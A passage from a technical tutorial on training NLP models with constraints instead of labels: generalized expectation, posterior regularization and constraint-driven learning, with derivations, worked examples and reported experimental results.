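Logistic regression trained with two labelled examples and the proportions did better than the SVM trained with 100 labelled examples. Comparing it with plain logistic regression isolates the effect of the proportions, which added 4.7 points with two labelled examples, 1.8 with 100 and nothing with 1,000. With two labelled examples and the proportions, the classifier was still only seven points better than random guessing.

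Adding entropy regularization to the proportions raised accuracy to 66.30%, level with the SVM. Entropy regularization alone can favour giving every input the same label with full confidence, which the proportions rule out. It also discourages equally uncertain predictions for every input, which the proportions alone allow. But the combination helped on only one other dataset, the newsgroup posts.

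Label regularization beat the other methods on tagging, names in news, and biomedical text at every amount of labelled data. On the newsgroup posts, naive Bayes with EM was better with more than one labelled example per class.

The model probably learned from the unlabelled inputs as well as from the class proportions, as we would expect from the covariance gradient. Outside the protein task, Mann and McCallum added equal numbers of labelled examples for each class where they could, although the classes were far from equally common. Knowing the true proportions might therefore explain some of the gains just by correcting this skew. But they also gave the true proportions to the naive Bayes classifier, and it usually did worse.

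### Wrong proportions, and proportions for sequences

As described earlier, understating the share of the largest class in the news data reduced accuracy only slightly. Mann and McCallum produced the wrong figures by adding the same number of imaginary examples to every class. As they added more, accuracy fell further and levelled off when the nine classes had nearly equal shares, about 11% each. This method never changes which class is the most common, so the test provides little evidence about how accuracy changes when someone gets the order of the classes wrong.

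They also estimated the proportions from random samples of labelled words. On the news data, samples larger than 1,000 words gave no further improvement. With 44 part-of-speech tags, accuracy still seemed to be rising at that size. Labelling a thousand words is a lot of work for a method meant to save labelling, and someone who has those labels could also train on them directly.

The sequence experiments applied CRFs to rental advertisements (2,000 unlabelled examples) and citations (1,000 unlabelled examples). The table shows accuracy in percent with and without the true field proportions.

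| Labelled examples | Advertisements, labels only | Advertisements, with proportions | Citations, labels only | Citations, with proportions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41.2 | 45.7 | 24.9 | 37.3 |
| 5 | 48.4 | 56.2 | 52.4 | 54.7 |
| 10 | 55.9 | 63.0 | 56.1 | 57.9 |
| 50 | 71.7 | 74.0 | 67.8 | 68.0 |
| 100 | 75.8 | 77.1 | 72.7 | 72.0 |

The proportions helped with advertisements throughout, but with citations the benefit was small after the first example and gone by the 100th. Mann and McCallum could not explain the difference between the two datasets.

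With 100 labelled advertisements, proportions estimated from them worked as well as the true ones, giving 77.4%. This is surprising because the estimate adds no information to the labelled data. Mann and McCallum suggest that the CRF may not have matched the proportions in its own training data, or that the unlabelled advertisements may have let it use new features.

### From proportions to labelled words

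Labelled words give the model more information because each word has its own target. They also prevent the model from meeting its targets by giving every document the same probability of being about hockey. If 90% of documents with "puck" and 10% of those with "pitcher" should be about hockey, no single probability can satisfy both targets.

Druck and colleagues trained document classifiers this way without any labelled documents. They used nine classification tasks and measured macro-F1, which balances missed documents against false alarms and averages the result over classes. To see how much the model learned about other words, they also trained a version that could use only the labelled words. On posts from 20 newsgroups, the full model scored 0.704 and the restricted one 0.643. Classifying each document by a vote among its labelled words, with no training, scored 0.554. The full model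 scored highest among the methods they compared on seven of the nine tasks. On web pages about finance and healthcare, voting scored 0.653 and the full model 0.583.

These scores depend on choosing good words, and here a program chose them using the true labels. Druck and colleagues also tried a more realistic procedure, which grouped words that occur together and offered the most prominent ones for labelling. For film reviews, only about 5 of the 50 words it offered were useful for telling positive reviews from negative ones, and the score fell from 0.797 to 0.623. Words that occur together tend to share a subject, which is a poor guide to whether the reviewer liked the film. For the 20 newsgroups, where the classes are subjects, the score fell only to 0.667. In a timed study, labelling words was faster than labelling documents.

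In *Generalized Expectation Criteria for Semi-Supervised Learning of Conditional Random Fields* (2008), Mann and McCallum applied labelled words to the rental advertisements. They used 33 words, three for each of 11 fields, including "kitchen" for features and "smoking" for restrictions. With no labelled advertisements, they reached 68.3% accuracy by setting a target of 99% for each word's usual field. Replacing the 99% with each word's actual distribution over fields raised accuracy to 73.0%, about the same as the 72.9% of a supervised CRF trained on 25 fully labelled advertisements. With 100 labelled advertisements, adding the words raised accuracy only from 79.4% to 80.5%.

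Covering more words improved accuracy more than estimating each word's distribution more exactly. When Mann and McCallum used 1,000 single-word labels to estimate the distributions of 33 words, accuracy was 72%. Spreading the same number of labels over 99 words raised it to nearly 76%, while using them to label whole advertisements gave only about 65%. But all 99 words were chosen using statistics of the labelled data, so a person choosing words unaided might do worse.

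### Rules about grammar

A dependency parser finds the parent of each word in a sentence. In "the dog barked", the parent of "the" is "dog", and the parent of "dog" is "barked". In *Semi-supervised Learning of Dependency Parsers using Generalized Expectation Criteria*, Druck, Mann and McCallum (2009) trained a parser from facts such as "when a determiner is directly to the left of a noun, the noun is usually its parent". The parser is a CRF over trees that scores each possible link between a word and a parent. They measured the gap between the target and the model's average with a squared distance instead of the KL divergence, so the gradient multiplies the covariance by twice that gap.

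The covariance is slow to compute here because it requires the probability that each pair of links occurs in the same tree. A sentence of $n$ words has about $n^2$ possible links and $n^4$ pairs of links. An ordinary parser of this type finds the probabilities of all single links in $O(n^3)$ time. Treating every pair separately would take $O(n^7)$ time, which Druck and colleagues reduced to $O(n^5)$. For a 60-word sentence, $n^5$ is still 3,600 times $n^3$. They also proposed an $O(n^3)$ approximation that treats most pairs of links as independent. Its accuracy was usually within 5% of the exact method's.

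On newspaper sentences of up to ten words, a parser trained with 20 constraints reached 61.3% accuracy. An unsupervised parser trained with EM reached 43.2%, and one trained with contrastive estimation, which learns by comparing sentences with altered versions of them, reached 57.6%. The 20 constraints came from sentences with known parses. When Druck and colleagues instead took 14 constraints from an existing list of grammar rules and used their own estimates of the targets, accuracy was 53.8%. Adding six more constraints raised it to 57.7%.

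They then tested sentences of up to 20 and up to 60 words in Dutch, Spanish and Turkish. On the shorter Spanish sentences, the trained parser reached 75.8% accuracy, about the same as a supervised parser trained on 40 to 80 parsed sentences. Adding up the targets for each link and choosing the best tree gave 71.2%, so most of the accuracy came from the constraints. Training helped much more with words whose parents no constraint covered, raising accuracy on them from 20.5% to 53.8% in the shorter Turkish sentences. The constraints, up to a few hundred per language, again came from parsed sentences, so the results don't show how long a linguist would need to write an equally good set.

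## Projecting predictions onto the constraints: posterior regularization

Posterior regularization avoids computing the covariance that slows generalized expectation on sequences by adding a second distribution over outputs, $q$. The constraints apply to $q$, and the model then learns from $q$ as if it were data. Graça, Ganchev and Taskar proposed the method in *Expectation Maximization and Posterior Constraints* (2007) to keep EM's hidden tags from drifting away from their intended meaning.

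### The allowed set and the objective

Let $X$ be all the unlabelled inputs and $Y$ a complete set of outputs for them. The allowed set $Q$ contains every distribution that meets the constraints:

$$Q=\{q(Y):\ \mathbb{E}_q[\phi(X,Y)]\le b\}$$

A rule of the form "at least" fits after a change of sign. For one verb per sentence, $\phi$ is minus the number of verbs and $b$ is $-1$. The distance from $Q$ to the model's posterior is the KL divergence of the closest member of $Q$, and training maximizes

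$$J(\theta)=L(\theta)-\min_{q\in Q}\mathrm{KL}\big(q(Y)\,\|\,p_\theta(Y\mid X)\big)$$

Here $L(\theta)$ is the log-probability of the data under the model, including any labelled examples and a prior on the parameters.

If $Q$ contains every distribution, the second term of the objective is zero and the ordinary EM objective remains. If $Q$ contains a single labelling $Y^*$, the divergence is $-\log p_\theta(Y^*\mid X)$, so the objective becomes $\log p_\theta(X,Y^*)$, which is supervised training on $Y^*$. Most useful rules fall between these two extremes.

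### Project, then refit

The training loop works on a function of both $q$ and $\theta$. Leaving out the prior and the labelled data, it has two equal forms:

$$F(q,\theta)=L(\theta)-\mathrm{KL}\big(q\,\|\,p_\theta(Y\mid X)\big)=\mathbb{E}_q[\log p_\theta(X,Y)]-\mathbb{E}_q[\log q(Y)]$$

Each form makes one step easy:

1. **Project.** Keep $\theta$ fixed and choose the $q$ in $Q$ that maximizes $F$. By the first form, this is the member of $Q$ closest to the model's posterior.
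2. **Refit.** Keep $q$ fixed and choose the $\theta$ that maximizes $F$. By the second form, only $\mathbb{E}_q[\log p_\theta(X,Y)]$ depends on $\theta$, so this is the ordinary M-step, with outputs weighted by $q$.

For an HMM, the second step is still weighted counting, and an existing EM program needs only the extra projection.

Ganchev and colleagues prove that the objective never decreases. Let $q_{t+1}$ be the projection for the parameters $\theta_t$. Then

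$$J(\theta_t)=F(q_{t+1},\theta_t)\le F(q_{t+1},\theta_{t+1})\le F(q_{t+2},\theta_{t+1})=J(\theta_{t+1})$$

The first inequality holds because $\theta_{t+1}$ is the best choice for $q_{t+1}$. The second holds because $q_{t+2}$ is the best member of $Q$ for $\theta_{t+1}$. The proof covers only the objective, so accuracy can still fall from one round to the next.

### One unknown per constraint

Taken literally, the projection has one unknown for each possible output. For the Andersen reference that means $13^{26}$ probabilities. Lagrange multipliers, the standard tool for optimizing under constraints, reduce this to a single unknown if there is one constraint. The multiplier $\lambda\ge 0$ handles the constraint, and $\gamma$ makes the probabilities sum to one:

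$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)+\lambda\big(\mathbb{E}_q[\phi]-b\big)+\gamma\Big(\sum_Y q(Y)-1\Big)$$

At the minimum, the derivative with respect to each $q(Y)$ is zero:

$$\log q(Y)+1-\log p(Y\mid X)+\lambda\phi(X,Y)+\gamma=0$$

Since $1+\gamma$ is the same for every output, it only rescales the result:

$$q(Y)=\frac{p(Y\mid X)\,e^{-\lambda\phi(X,Y)}}{Z(\lambda)},\qquad Z(\lambda)=\sum_Y p(Y\mid X)\,e^{-\lambda\phi(X,Y)}$$

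This is the reweighted posterior used earlier for the punctuation rule. The same exponential form appears again below, in distilling rules into neural networks and in reinforcement learning.

Substituting $q$ back into the Lagrangian leaves a problem in $\lambda$ alone, called the dual:

$$\max_{\lambda\ge 0}\ -\lambda b-\log Z(\lambda)$$

With several constraints, $\lambda$ has one number for each. The dual is concave, so a simple uphill search finds its maximum. The dual's slope is $\mathbb{E}_q[\phi]-b$, the amount by which $q$ still breaks each constraint. If the model already meets every constraint, $\lambda$ stays at zero and $q$ equals the model's posterior.

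The sum in $Z(\lambda)$ still covers every output, but when $\phi$ is decomposable, $q$ keeps the model's structure, so the forward algorithm can compute the sum. Each trial value of $\lambda$ then takes one forward and one backward sweep.

### A sentence of two words

Suppose a model tags two words independently and gives them probabilities of 0.3 and 0.2 of being verbs. The expected number of verbs is 0.5, but the rule requires it to be at least one.

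The projection multiplies the odds of "verb" by $e^\lambda$ for both words. The odds start at $3/7$ and $1/4$. For the two new probabilities to sum to 1, the new odds must multiply to 1:

$$\frac{3}{7}e^\lambda\cdot\frac14 e^\lambda=1,\qquad e^\lambda=\sqrt{28/3}\approx 3.055$$

So $\lambda=\ln 3.055\approx 1.12$, and the probabilities become 0.567 and 0.433. A program would reach the same value by following the slope. The expected number of verbs is 0.5 too low at $\lambda=0$ and 0.057 too low at $\lambda=1$.

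The table compares this projection with exact enforcement, which removes the output with no verb and rescales the others.

| | Model | At least one verb on average | At least one verb always |
|---|---|---|---|
| First word is a verb | 0.300 | 0.567 | 0.682 |
| Second word is a verb | 0.200 | 0.433 | 0.455 |
| No verb | 56% | 24.6% | 0% |
| Exactly one verb | 38% | 50.9% | 86.4% |
| Two verbs | 6% | 24.6% | 13.6% |
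| KL divergence from the model | 0 | 0.292 | 0.821 |

After the projection, the sentence still has about a 25% chance of containing no verb. The probability of two verbs has quadrupled, because outputs with two verbs make up for those with none. The benefit is that the two words remain independent, as they were in the model. Exact enforcement makes them dependent, because the second word must be a verb if the first isn't.

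### Slack and penalties

Slack and penalties, the two remedies for incompatible constraints, both change the dual. Allowing slack of total size $\varepsilon$ subtracts $\varepsilon\|\lambda\|$ from the dual objective, which discourages large multipliers. A penalty of $\sigma$ per unit of violation instead limits the size of $\lambda$ to at most $\sigma$.

In the two-word example, $\lambda$ needs to reach 1.12. With $\sigma=0.5$ it stops at 0.5, and the expected number of verbs rises only to 0.71. With $\sigma=2$ the limit has no effect. Allowing a slack of 0.1 gives an expected number of 0.9 verbs and $\lambda=0.912$, the same result as setting $\sigma=0.912$. Ganchev and colleagues note that for every slack there is a value of $\sigma$ that leads to the same parameters.

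A third setting multiplies the whole divergence term by a factor $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. The refitting step then uses a mixture with weight $\alpha$ on the projected distribution and $1-\alpha$ on the model's own posterior. The loop can't handle values of $\alpha$ above 1.

### Models that don't generate the text

A CRF defines only $p(y\mid x)$, so unlabelled text has no likelihood to maximize. The CRF's objective keeps the log-probability of the labelled examples, the prior and the divergence from $Q$. The projection step stays the same, and the refitting step trains the CRF on the unlabelled inputs with $q$ as soft labels.

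With no labelled data and no prior, every posterior in $Q$ gets the maximum score of zero. When the constraints are label proportions, the flat solution from generalized expectation lies in $Q$, so it is optimal here too.

Alternating projections, mentioned earlier as an alternative to the covariance, began as an approximation to generalized expectation. Ganchev and colleagues show that its objective is identical to that of posterior regularization with a penalty.

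### Aligning words with their translations

In word alignment, the hidden variable records which source word each word of a translation corresponds to. The HMM for this task assigns each translated word a source position, usually near the one assigned to the previous word. EM training gives the model a well-known fault called the garbage collector effect. A rare source word occurs in few sentences, so the model can fit that word's translation probabilities to other words in those sentences that are hard to explain, and rare words end up with four or five links each.

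Graça, Ganchev and Taskar (2010), in *Learning Tractable Word Alignment Models with Complex Constraints*, tested two remedies on six pairs of European languages. The first, the constraint described earlier, allows each source word at most one link on average. The second trains a model in each direction and requires both to give every link the same probability. Its constraint feature is $+1$ if the forward model uses the link and $-1$ if the backward model does, and the target is 0.

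They compared precision, the share of proposed links that are correct, after setting each model to find the same share of the true links as IBM Model 4, an older and more complex model that relies on approximate search. Averaged over the 12 directions, precision was higher than the plain HMM's by a relative 10% for IBM Model 4, 11% with the one-link constraint and 14% with the agreement constraint. The constrained HMMs beat IBM Model 4 in nine of the 12 directions. For rare words in the English–French test, precision rose by up to 50 percentage points, with a slight loss of correct links.

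The one-link constraint can also make too many links one-to-one. For English–Portuguese, it raised the share of one-to-one links from 84.7% to 95.8%, well above the annotators' 90.8%. For English–French, it raised the share from 78% to 97.3%, close to the annotators' 98.1%. In one English–French sentence, "met" correctly corresponds to "est ouverte", but both constraints removed that alignment because it links one word to two.

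Better alignments had a less certain effect on machine translation. Graça and colleagues trained translation systems in six directions and scored them with BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations. In each direction, the better of the two constraints beat the plain HMM, by 0.1 to 2.6 points. But the agreement constraint on its own scored below the plain HMM in two directions, and the researchers found the pattern hard to explain.

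The projections were also slow. On 10,000 English–French sentence pairs, training with the agreement constraint took 14 minutes when the search for $\lambda$ stopped early and over four hours when it ran to a tight tolerance. Stopping early was not worth the time saved, because it reduced the area under the precision-recall curve from 85% to 70%.

### Making two classifiers agree

Some inputs contain two separate sources of evidence, called views. For example, to classify a name in a news story, one model can use the name itself and another can use the words around it. A person can know that the two models should agree even if neither is right.

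Let the two models give label probabilities $p_1(y)$ and $p_2(y)$. The constraint requires both labels to have the same distribution under $q$. No search is necessary here, because the projection has an explicit solution for each model:

$$q(y)\propto\sqrt{p_1(y)\,p_2(y)}$$

If one model gives "person" a probability of 0.9 and the other gives it 0.6, the projection gives 0.79. An ordinary average would give 0.75, so the more confident model has more influence here. Both models then train on the shared distribution.

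Ganchev and colleagues trained two name classifiers to agree, using 500 labelled names and roughly 30,000 unlabelled ones. Accuracy rose from 74.0% for a single log-linear classifier to 76.4%. Combining two models trained only on the labelled names gave 74.4%, so most of the gain came from the agreement training. With 2,000 labelled names, accuracy rose from 83.4% to 84.8%.

They also trained classifiers on reviews of one kind of product and tested them on another, for example from books to kitchen goods. Over 12 such transfers, agreement added an average of 2.07 points to the log-linear classifier's accuracy, while CoBoosting, an earlier two-view method, added 0.33.

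Experiments on finding noun phrases show the limits of the benefit. One CRF used the current word and its part of speech, and the other used the neighbouring words and their parts of speech. The scores are F1, which combines precision with the share of true phrases found.

| Labelled sentences | Single CRF | Two CRFs trained to agree |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 73.2 | 78.2 |
| 20 | 79.4 | 84.2 |
| 50 | 86.3 | 86.9 |
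| 100 | 88.5 | 88.9 |
| 200 | 89.6 | 89.6 |
| 500 | 91.3 | 90.6 |
| 1,000 | 91.6 | 91.1 |

The constraint assumes that each view is sufficient on its own. This is probably a useful approximation when labels are scarce, but it probably hurts once there are enough labels to learn how the two views interact.

### Carrying a parser into another language

English has good parsers, and many other languages have text with an English translation. If two English words are linked as parent and child and both have counterparts in the other language, those counterparts are often linked too. Copying every such link gives an incomplete and partly wrong tree, because translations are loose and both the English parses and the word alignments contain errors.

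Ganchev and colleagues placed one constraint on each sentence, requiring its parse to contain, on average, at least 90% of the copied links. If there are ten, the expected number in the parse must be at least nine, so the parser can reject an implausible one. They chose 90% without using parsed sentences in the new language, by checking how well the models preserved copied links in text held out from training.

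The baseline added copied links in random order, filled the gaps at random and trained an ordinary parser on the result. The table gives the percentage of words with the correct parent, after training on 10,000 sentences and testing on sentences of up to ten words. The generative parser models the sentence and its tree together, while the discriminative one models only the tree.

| Training | Bulgarian | Spanish |
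|---|---|---|
| Generative parser, EM without English | 55.4 | 41.7 |
| Generative parser, random completion | 66.5 | 68.2 |
| Generative parser, posterior regularization | 67.8 | 69.5 |
| Discriminative parser, random completion | 63.8 | 67.6 |
| Discriminative parser, posterior regularization | 66.9 | 70.6 |

Most of the improvement over EM came from the copied links, since even random completion did far better than EM. The constraint added another 1.3 points for the generative parser and about 3 for the discriminative one. *Dependency Grammar Induction via Bitext Projection Constraints* (Ganchev, Gillenwater and Taskar, 2009), an earlier report of the work, found that the transferred parsers could also beat supervised ones when few parsed sentences were available.

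### Limiting the tags of each word

The word "run" can be a noun or a verb, but never a determiner. Most words have only one or two possible parts of speech, yet an HMM trained with EM gives many words some probability of almost every tag. Bayesian priors that favour sparse parameters don't express the rule that each word should have few tags, because they encourage each tag to produce few words.

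A penalty can express the preference for few tags per word. It takes the highest probability of each tag over all occurrences of each word and adds up these maxima. Suppose "run" occurs three times, with noun probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, verb probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.8, and an adjective probability of 0.1 at the third occurrence only. The penalty for "run" is $0.9+0.8+0.1=1.8$. Another occurrence that is clearly a noun adds almost nothing, while the first use of a new tag adds its full probability. The projection therefore removes tags that only a few occurrences support.

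Graça, Ganchev and colleagues, in *Posterior vs. Parameter Sparsity in Latent Variable Models*, applied the penalty to English, Bulgarian and Portuguese and raised accuracy by 2.5 to 8.7 points over EM. Variational Bayes, which uses the sparse priors, lowered accuracy in most cases.

The size of such gains depends on how the hidden states are scored. They have no names, so the evaluator has to match them with real tags. In the 2010 experiments, the penalty clearly helped when several states could share a tag. When each tag could be matched to only one state, it still beat EM but did not always beat variational Bayes, partly because it spread nouns over four states.

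*Posterior Sparsity in Unsupervised Dependency Parsing* (Gillenwater, Ganchev and colleagues, 2011) used the same kind of penalty to limit which tags can be parents of which others. EM often makes determiners the parents of nouns, and the penalty corrected this in many languages. In English, accuracy on short sentences rose from 45.8% to as much as 62.0% with the same basic parsing model. Across 12 languages, the better version of the penalty beat EM by an average of 6.5 points. The researchers tuned the penalty's strength on the English test set, so the English figure is somewhat optimistic. They reused that strength for the other 11 languages.

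### Predicting with the model or with the projection

After training, a user can predict from the model's posterior $p$, or project it onto the constraints again and predict from $q$. Ganchev and colleagues found that projecting improved both word alignment and the two-view classifiers. In both tasks, the constraint applies to each new input separately and uses only information available at prediction time.

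The one-link constraint was still more useful in training than at prediction time. An alignment model trained with it and used without projection beat a model trained with EM and projected only at prediction time. The agreement constraint had more effect at prediction time.

The transferred parsers had to predict from $p$, since new sentences come without a translation. With the limit on tags per word, the researchers also predicted from $p$, because a test set might need a different penalty strength and they wanted to avoid tuning a second value. Gillenwater and colleagues tried projecting the test set with their similar penalty, but it made the parses worse, perhaps because the test set was smaller and the same penalty, spread over fewer occurrences, changed each one more.

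### Where the method can fail

You can tell from the dual when no distribution meets the constraints. If the two-word sentence had to contain three verbs, for example, the slope would stay above 1 however large $\lambda$ became, and the search would never converge.

**The model can't reach the allowed set.** With the HMM and the punctuation rule, for example, the divergence term stays above zero however long training runs. Because the projection multiplies the model's probabilities, it also can't raise an output's probability from zero, whatever the constraints.

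**Training stops at a local optimum.** Constraints can reduce this problem. The unsupervised generative parser gave very different results after small changes to its starting parameters or training sample. With copied links, it learned well even from equal starting values. But Gillenwater and colleagues still found many local optima. For one English model, raising the penalty strength from 80 to 100 cut accuracy from 62.4% to 57.1%. The objective on held-out text was no help in choosing the strength, which is a serious difficulty for someone without parsed sentences.

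**The constraints may not hold on new data.** Training brings the posterior close to $Q$ only on the text it uses. Ganchev and colleagues report that the constraints usually hold approximately on other text if the model is flexible enough, but nothing guarantees it.

### A distribution over models

Posterior regularization constrains the hidden outputs but estimates a single value of $\theta$, whereas a Bayesian analysis keeps a distribution over models. Zhu, Chen and Xing (2012) extended the constraints to that distribution in *Bayesian Inference with Posterior Regularization and applications to Infinite Latent SVMs* and called the result regularized Bayesian inference.

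They start from the fact that Bayes' rule is itself the solution of an optimization problem. Let $M$ be a model, including its parameters and any hidden variables, with prior $\pi(M)$, and let $D$ be the data. The ordinary Bayesian posterior is the distribution $q(M)$ that minimizes

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(q(M)\,\|\,\pi(M)\big)-\mathbb{E}_q[\log p(D\mid M)]$$

This expression equals the divergence from $q$ to the Bayesian posterior, minus the constant $\log p(D)$, so its minimum is at the posterior. Once it is an optimization problem, adding constraints or penalties on expectations under $q$ is straightforward. For features $\psi(M,D)$ with weights $\lambda$, written with the same sign as before, the solution is

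$$q(M)\propto\pi(M)\,p(D\mid M)\,e^{-\lambda\psi(M,D)}$$

If $\psi$ depends only on the model, the extra factor amounts to a different prior. If it also depends on the data, the result may not correspond to any combination of prior and likelihood, so the method can express knowledge that Bayes' rule alone can't. Zhu and colleagues used this freedom to build classifiers that learn how many hidden features to use, with constraints that require the correct label to outscore the others by a margin. They also warn that the constrained posterior may be inconsistent, meaning it may not settle on the true model even with unlimited data.

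## Relabelling under constraints, and choosing among the three methods

Generalized expectation and posterior regularization both turn a rule into a requirement on an average. Constraint-driven learning instead applies the rule to each output. For each unlabelled text, it keeps one or more labellings that score well after penalties for broken rules, rather than the full distribution over labellings, and trains on them as if a person had supplied them.

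### The training loop

The score of a labelling $y$ is the model's log-probability minus a penalty for each violation:

$$s(x,y)=\log p(x,y)-\sum_k\rho_k\,d_k(x,y)$$

Here $d_k$ counts the violations of rule $k$, and $\rho_k$ is the penalty for one violation. Because the score is a logarithm, each violation in effect divides the labelling's probability by $e^{\rho_k}$. In the toy chain, the wrong tagging ATT is 1.29 times as probable as the correct AAT, so any penalty above $\log 1.29\approx 0.25$ puts AAT first.

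Chang and colleagues begin by training a model $\theta_0$ on the labelled examples, without the rules. They then repeat three steps:

1. **Relabel.** For each unlabelled text, find the $K$ labellings with the highest scores.
2. **Retrain.** Train a new model on all these labellings, with equal weights and without the rules.
3. **Mix.** Set $\theta=\gamma\theta_0+(1-\gamma)\theta_{\text{new}}$.

The rules act only during relabelling, so retraining can use an existing program for the plain model. Mixing keeps the parameters from drifting too far from the labelled data. Every round relabels all the texts, so a later round can correct an early mistake, whereas self-training, an older method, never revises a label once it has assigned it.

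The right value of $\gamma$ is hard to know in advance. In 2007, Chang and colleagues used 0.1, which gives the first model a tenth of the weight. In their 2012 experiments, they used 0.9 in the same formula and reported that this was not the best value for very small labelled sets. Anyone using the method probably needs to set aside some labelled examples to choose $\gamma$.

### Why keep more than one labelling

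Suppose the output is a string of ones and zeros, the rule is "ones, then zeros", and the model's best output is 11101000. Changing the fourth symbol gives 11111000, and changing the fifth gives 11100000. Both repairs take one change, and the model may score the two results about equally.

With $K=1$, training treats one of these repairs as certain, and the next model will be more likely to repeat that choice. With $K=2$, training counts the fourth symbol as half a one and half a zero, and does the same for the fifth. The other six symbols are the same in both repairs, so the model learns them with full weight.

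Weighting the labellings equally discards information about how much better one is than another. In the toy chain, four taggings obey the punctuation rule. With $K=4$, training would count the full stop as half author and half title, although title has only 13.5% of the model's probability among those four. This problem is smaller for long outputs, because the best 50 of $13^{26}$ taggings are likely to be similar.

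In the 2007 experiments, raising $K$ from 1 to 50 improved accuracy by 1.8 points with five labelled citations and with rules applied at prediction time. In every other setting, it changed accuracy by less than one point. The 2012 version of the algorithm keeps only the best labelling.

### Setting the penalties

Ideally, the violation count would be the smallest number of labels that must change for the output to obey the rule. This can be hard to compute, so Chang and colleagues use the left-to-right count described earlier. The two counts can differ. If four words with no punctuation between them are labelled author, author, date, date, the left-to-right count is 1 because there is only one illegal transition, from author to date, but repairing the labels takes two changes.

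A rule such as "a title must appear" can't be checked until the output is complete. If every token before the title counted as a violation, the search would start the title as early as possible. For such rules, Chang and colleagues count only whether the rule is violated, not how many times.

"Guiding Semi-Supervision with Constraint-Driven Learning" (2007) gave every rule for a task the same fixed penalty, tuned on held-out examples. The penalty was 9.2 for citations, so each violation divided a labelling's probability by about 10,000. For advertisements it was 2.3, which divided the probability by about 10. The paper did not train the penalties because training could have let the data override the stated knowledge.

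The 2012 version estimates the penalties from labelled data. If a fraction $P_k$ of the labelled tokens violate rule $k$, its penalty is

$$\rho_k=\log\frac{1-P_k}{P_k}$$

If one token in 100 breaks a rule, the rule gets a penalty of 4.6. A rule with no violations in the labelled data gets an infinite penalty, and with only five labelled examples, a rule can easily have no violations by chance.

Learned penalties helped most when there were many labels. With 300 labelled citations, they gave 94.3% accuracy, compared with 92.8% for unbreakable rules. With 100 labelled advertisements, they gave 82.0%, compared with 79.6%. With only five labelled citations, unbreakable rules were slightly more accurate, at 78.2% compared with 77.7%.

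Chang and colleagues found a larger difference with the structured perceptron, a model that adjusts its weights whenever its best labelling is wrong. With five labelled citations, training without the rules and enforcing them strictly at prediction time gave 68.7%, while learning the penalties along with the weights gave 62.3%. With 300 labelled citations, learning the penalties gave 94.6% and the first method gave 92.6%.

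### Searching for the best labelling

Rules that link distant parts of an output rule out the ordinary Viterbi algorithm. Chang and colleagues describe three alternatives:

- **Integer linear programming** represents each decision as a variable that is 0 or 1 and each rule as a linear inequality. For example, let $t_i$ be 1 if a title begins at token $i$. The rule that a reference has at most one title is then $\sum_i t_i\le 1$. A general-purpose solver finds the exact optimum, but it can be too slow on very large problems.
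- **A\* search** extends partial labellings from left to right. It ranks each one by its score so far plus the best score the model could give the remaining tokens if there were no rules, which Viterbi can compute. Penalties only lower a score, so this estimate is never too low, and the first complete labelling to reach the top of the ranking is the best one. The list of partial labellings can use a lot of memory.
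- **Beam search**, described earlier, needs only a fixed amount of memory but can miss the best answer.

Chang and colleagues used beam search and found that it worked well, but they did not compare it with the exact methods.

### How much the rules helped

The 2007 experiments used 11 rules for citations and 14 for advertisements, although two of the 14 are identical. Chang and colleagues ran five rounds of relabelling on 1,000 unlabelled texts and measured accuracy on 100 others. They averaged each result over five random choices of the labelled set. The table shows accuracy in percent, with $K=50$ wherever the rules were used in training.

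| Labelled texts | Labels only | Labels, rules at prediction | Relabelling without rules | Relabelling without rules, rules at prediction | Relabelling with rules | Relabelling with rules, rules at prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 citations | 55.1 | 66.6 | 63.6 | 72.5 | 71.0 | 77.8 |
| 20 citations | 70.1 | 81.1 | 75.0 | 84.0 | 79.4 | 86.1 |
| 300 citations | 86.1 | 92.5 | 87.1 | 93.4 | 88.2 | 93.5 |
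| 5 advertisements | 55.2 | 59.4 | 60.5 | 63.6 | 66.0 | 69.6 |
| 20 advertisements | 68.1 | 71.9 | 72.0 | 75.7 | 74.6 | 78.1 |
| 100 advertisements | 76.3 | 80.4 | 77.6 | 81.2 | 78.6 | 81.7 |

If the rules are available at prediction time, the difference between the fourth and last columns of accuracies is the gain from using them in training. With five labelled texts, this gain is 5.3 points for citations and 6.0 for advertisements. With the largest labelled sets, it is 0.1 points for citations and 0.5 for advertisements.

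Chang and colleagues point out that 20 labelled citations with rules do as well as 300 without them. But applying the same rules to the model trained on 300 citations would raise its accuracy from 86.1% to 92.5%.

In the 2012 tests of single rules, a few rules produced most of the gain in accuracy. For advertisements, with five labelled examples and relabelling, the punctuation rule alone raised accuracy from 60.8% to 68.8%. Requiring each field to have at least three words, again as the only rule, raised it from 60.8% to 63.9%. None of the 11 word lists, such as "*smoking*, *dogs* and *cats* belong to restrictions", added more than 0.4 points on its own.

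Chang and colleagues argue that such local rules become useful when combined with rules about the whole output, but the evidence is mixed. Using all the rules together added 13.1 points on citations, slightly more than the 12.2-point sum of their separate gains. On advertisements, it added 10.0 points, less than the sum of 11.9.

The researchers also compared soft and hard EM without rules, using five labelled examples. Soft EM became less accurate as training continued, while hard EM's accuracy hardly changed after five rounds. Hard EM with rules was clearly better than both. Because soft EM was run only without rules, we can't tell from this comparison whether constraint-driven learning is better than posterior regularization.

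Another option is to build the rule into the model. A semi-Markov CRF scores whole fields instead of single tokens, so "this field ends at a punctuation mark" can be a model feature. With 300 labelled citations and no other rule, this model reached 92.5%, or 94.6% when it could also use field length. An HMM with the punctuation rule added at prediction time reached 93.4%. With five labelled citations, the HMM reached 63.7%, against 50.7% for the semi-Markov CRF without field length and 60.1% with it. The semi-Markov CRF therefore beat the HMM only when it had many labels and could use field length, and the researchers could not make it competitive on advertisements.

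### A Bayesian model behind all three

Liang and colleagues treat a stated fact as a noisy measurement of the hidden outputs. The person reports a value $b$ near the true value $\phi(X,Y)$ of a constraint feature. A noise model $p_N(b\mid\phi(X,Y))$ specifies how likely each report is. For instance, it may allow any report within a distance $\varepsilon$ of the true value and no others.

The best parameters then maximize

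$$L(\theta)+\log\mathbb{E}_{p_\theta(Y\mid X)}\big[p_N(b\mid\phi(X,Y))\big]$$

where $L(\theta)$ covers the labelled data and the prior. The second term averages over every possible labelling of the whole collection, so it is usually impossible to compute exactly. Ganchev, Graça and colleagues show which approximation leads to each of the three methods.

**Generalized expectation** takes the average before applying the noise model, which gives $\log p_N(b\mid\mathbb{E}_{p_\theta}[\phi])$. If the noise is normally distributed, this is a squared distance between the target and the model's average. Averaging first is an approximation that becomes exact when the model is certain of every output.

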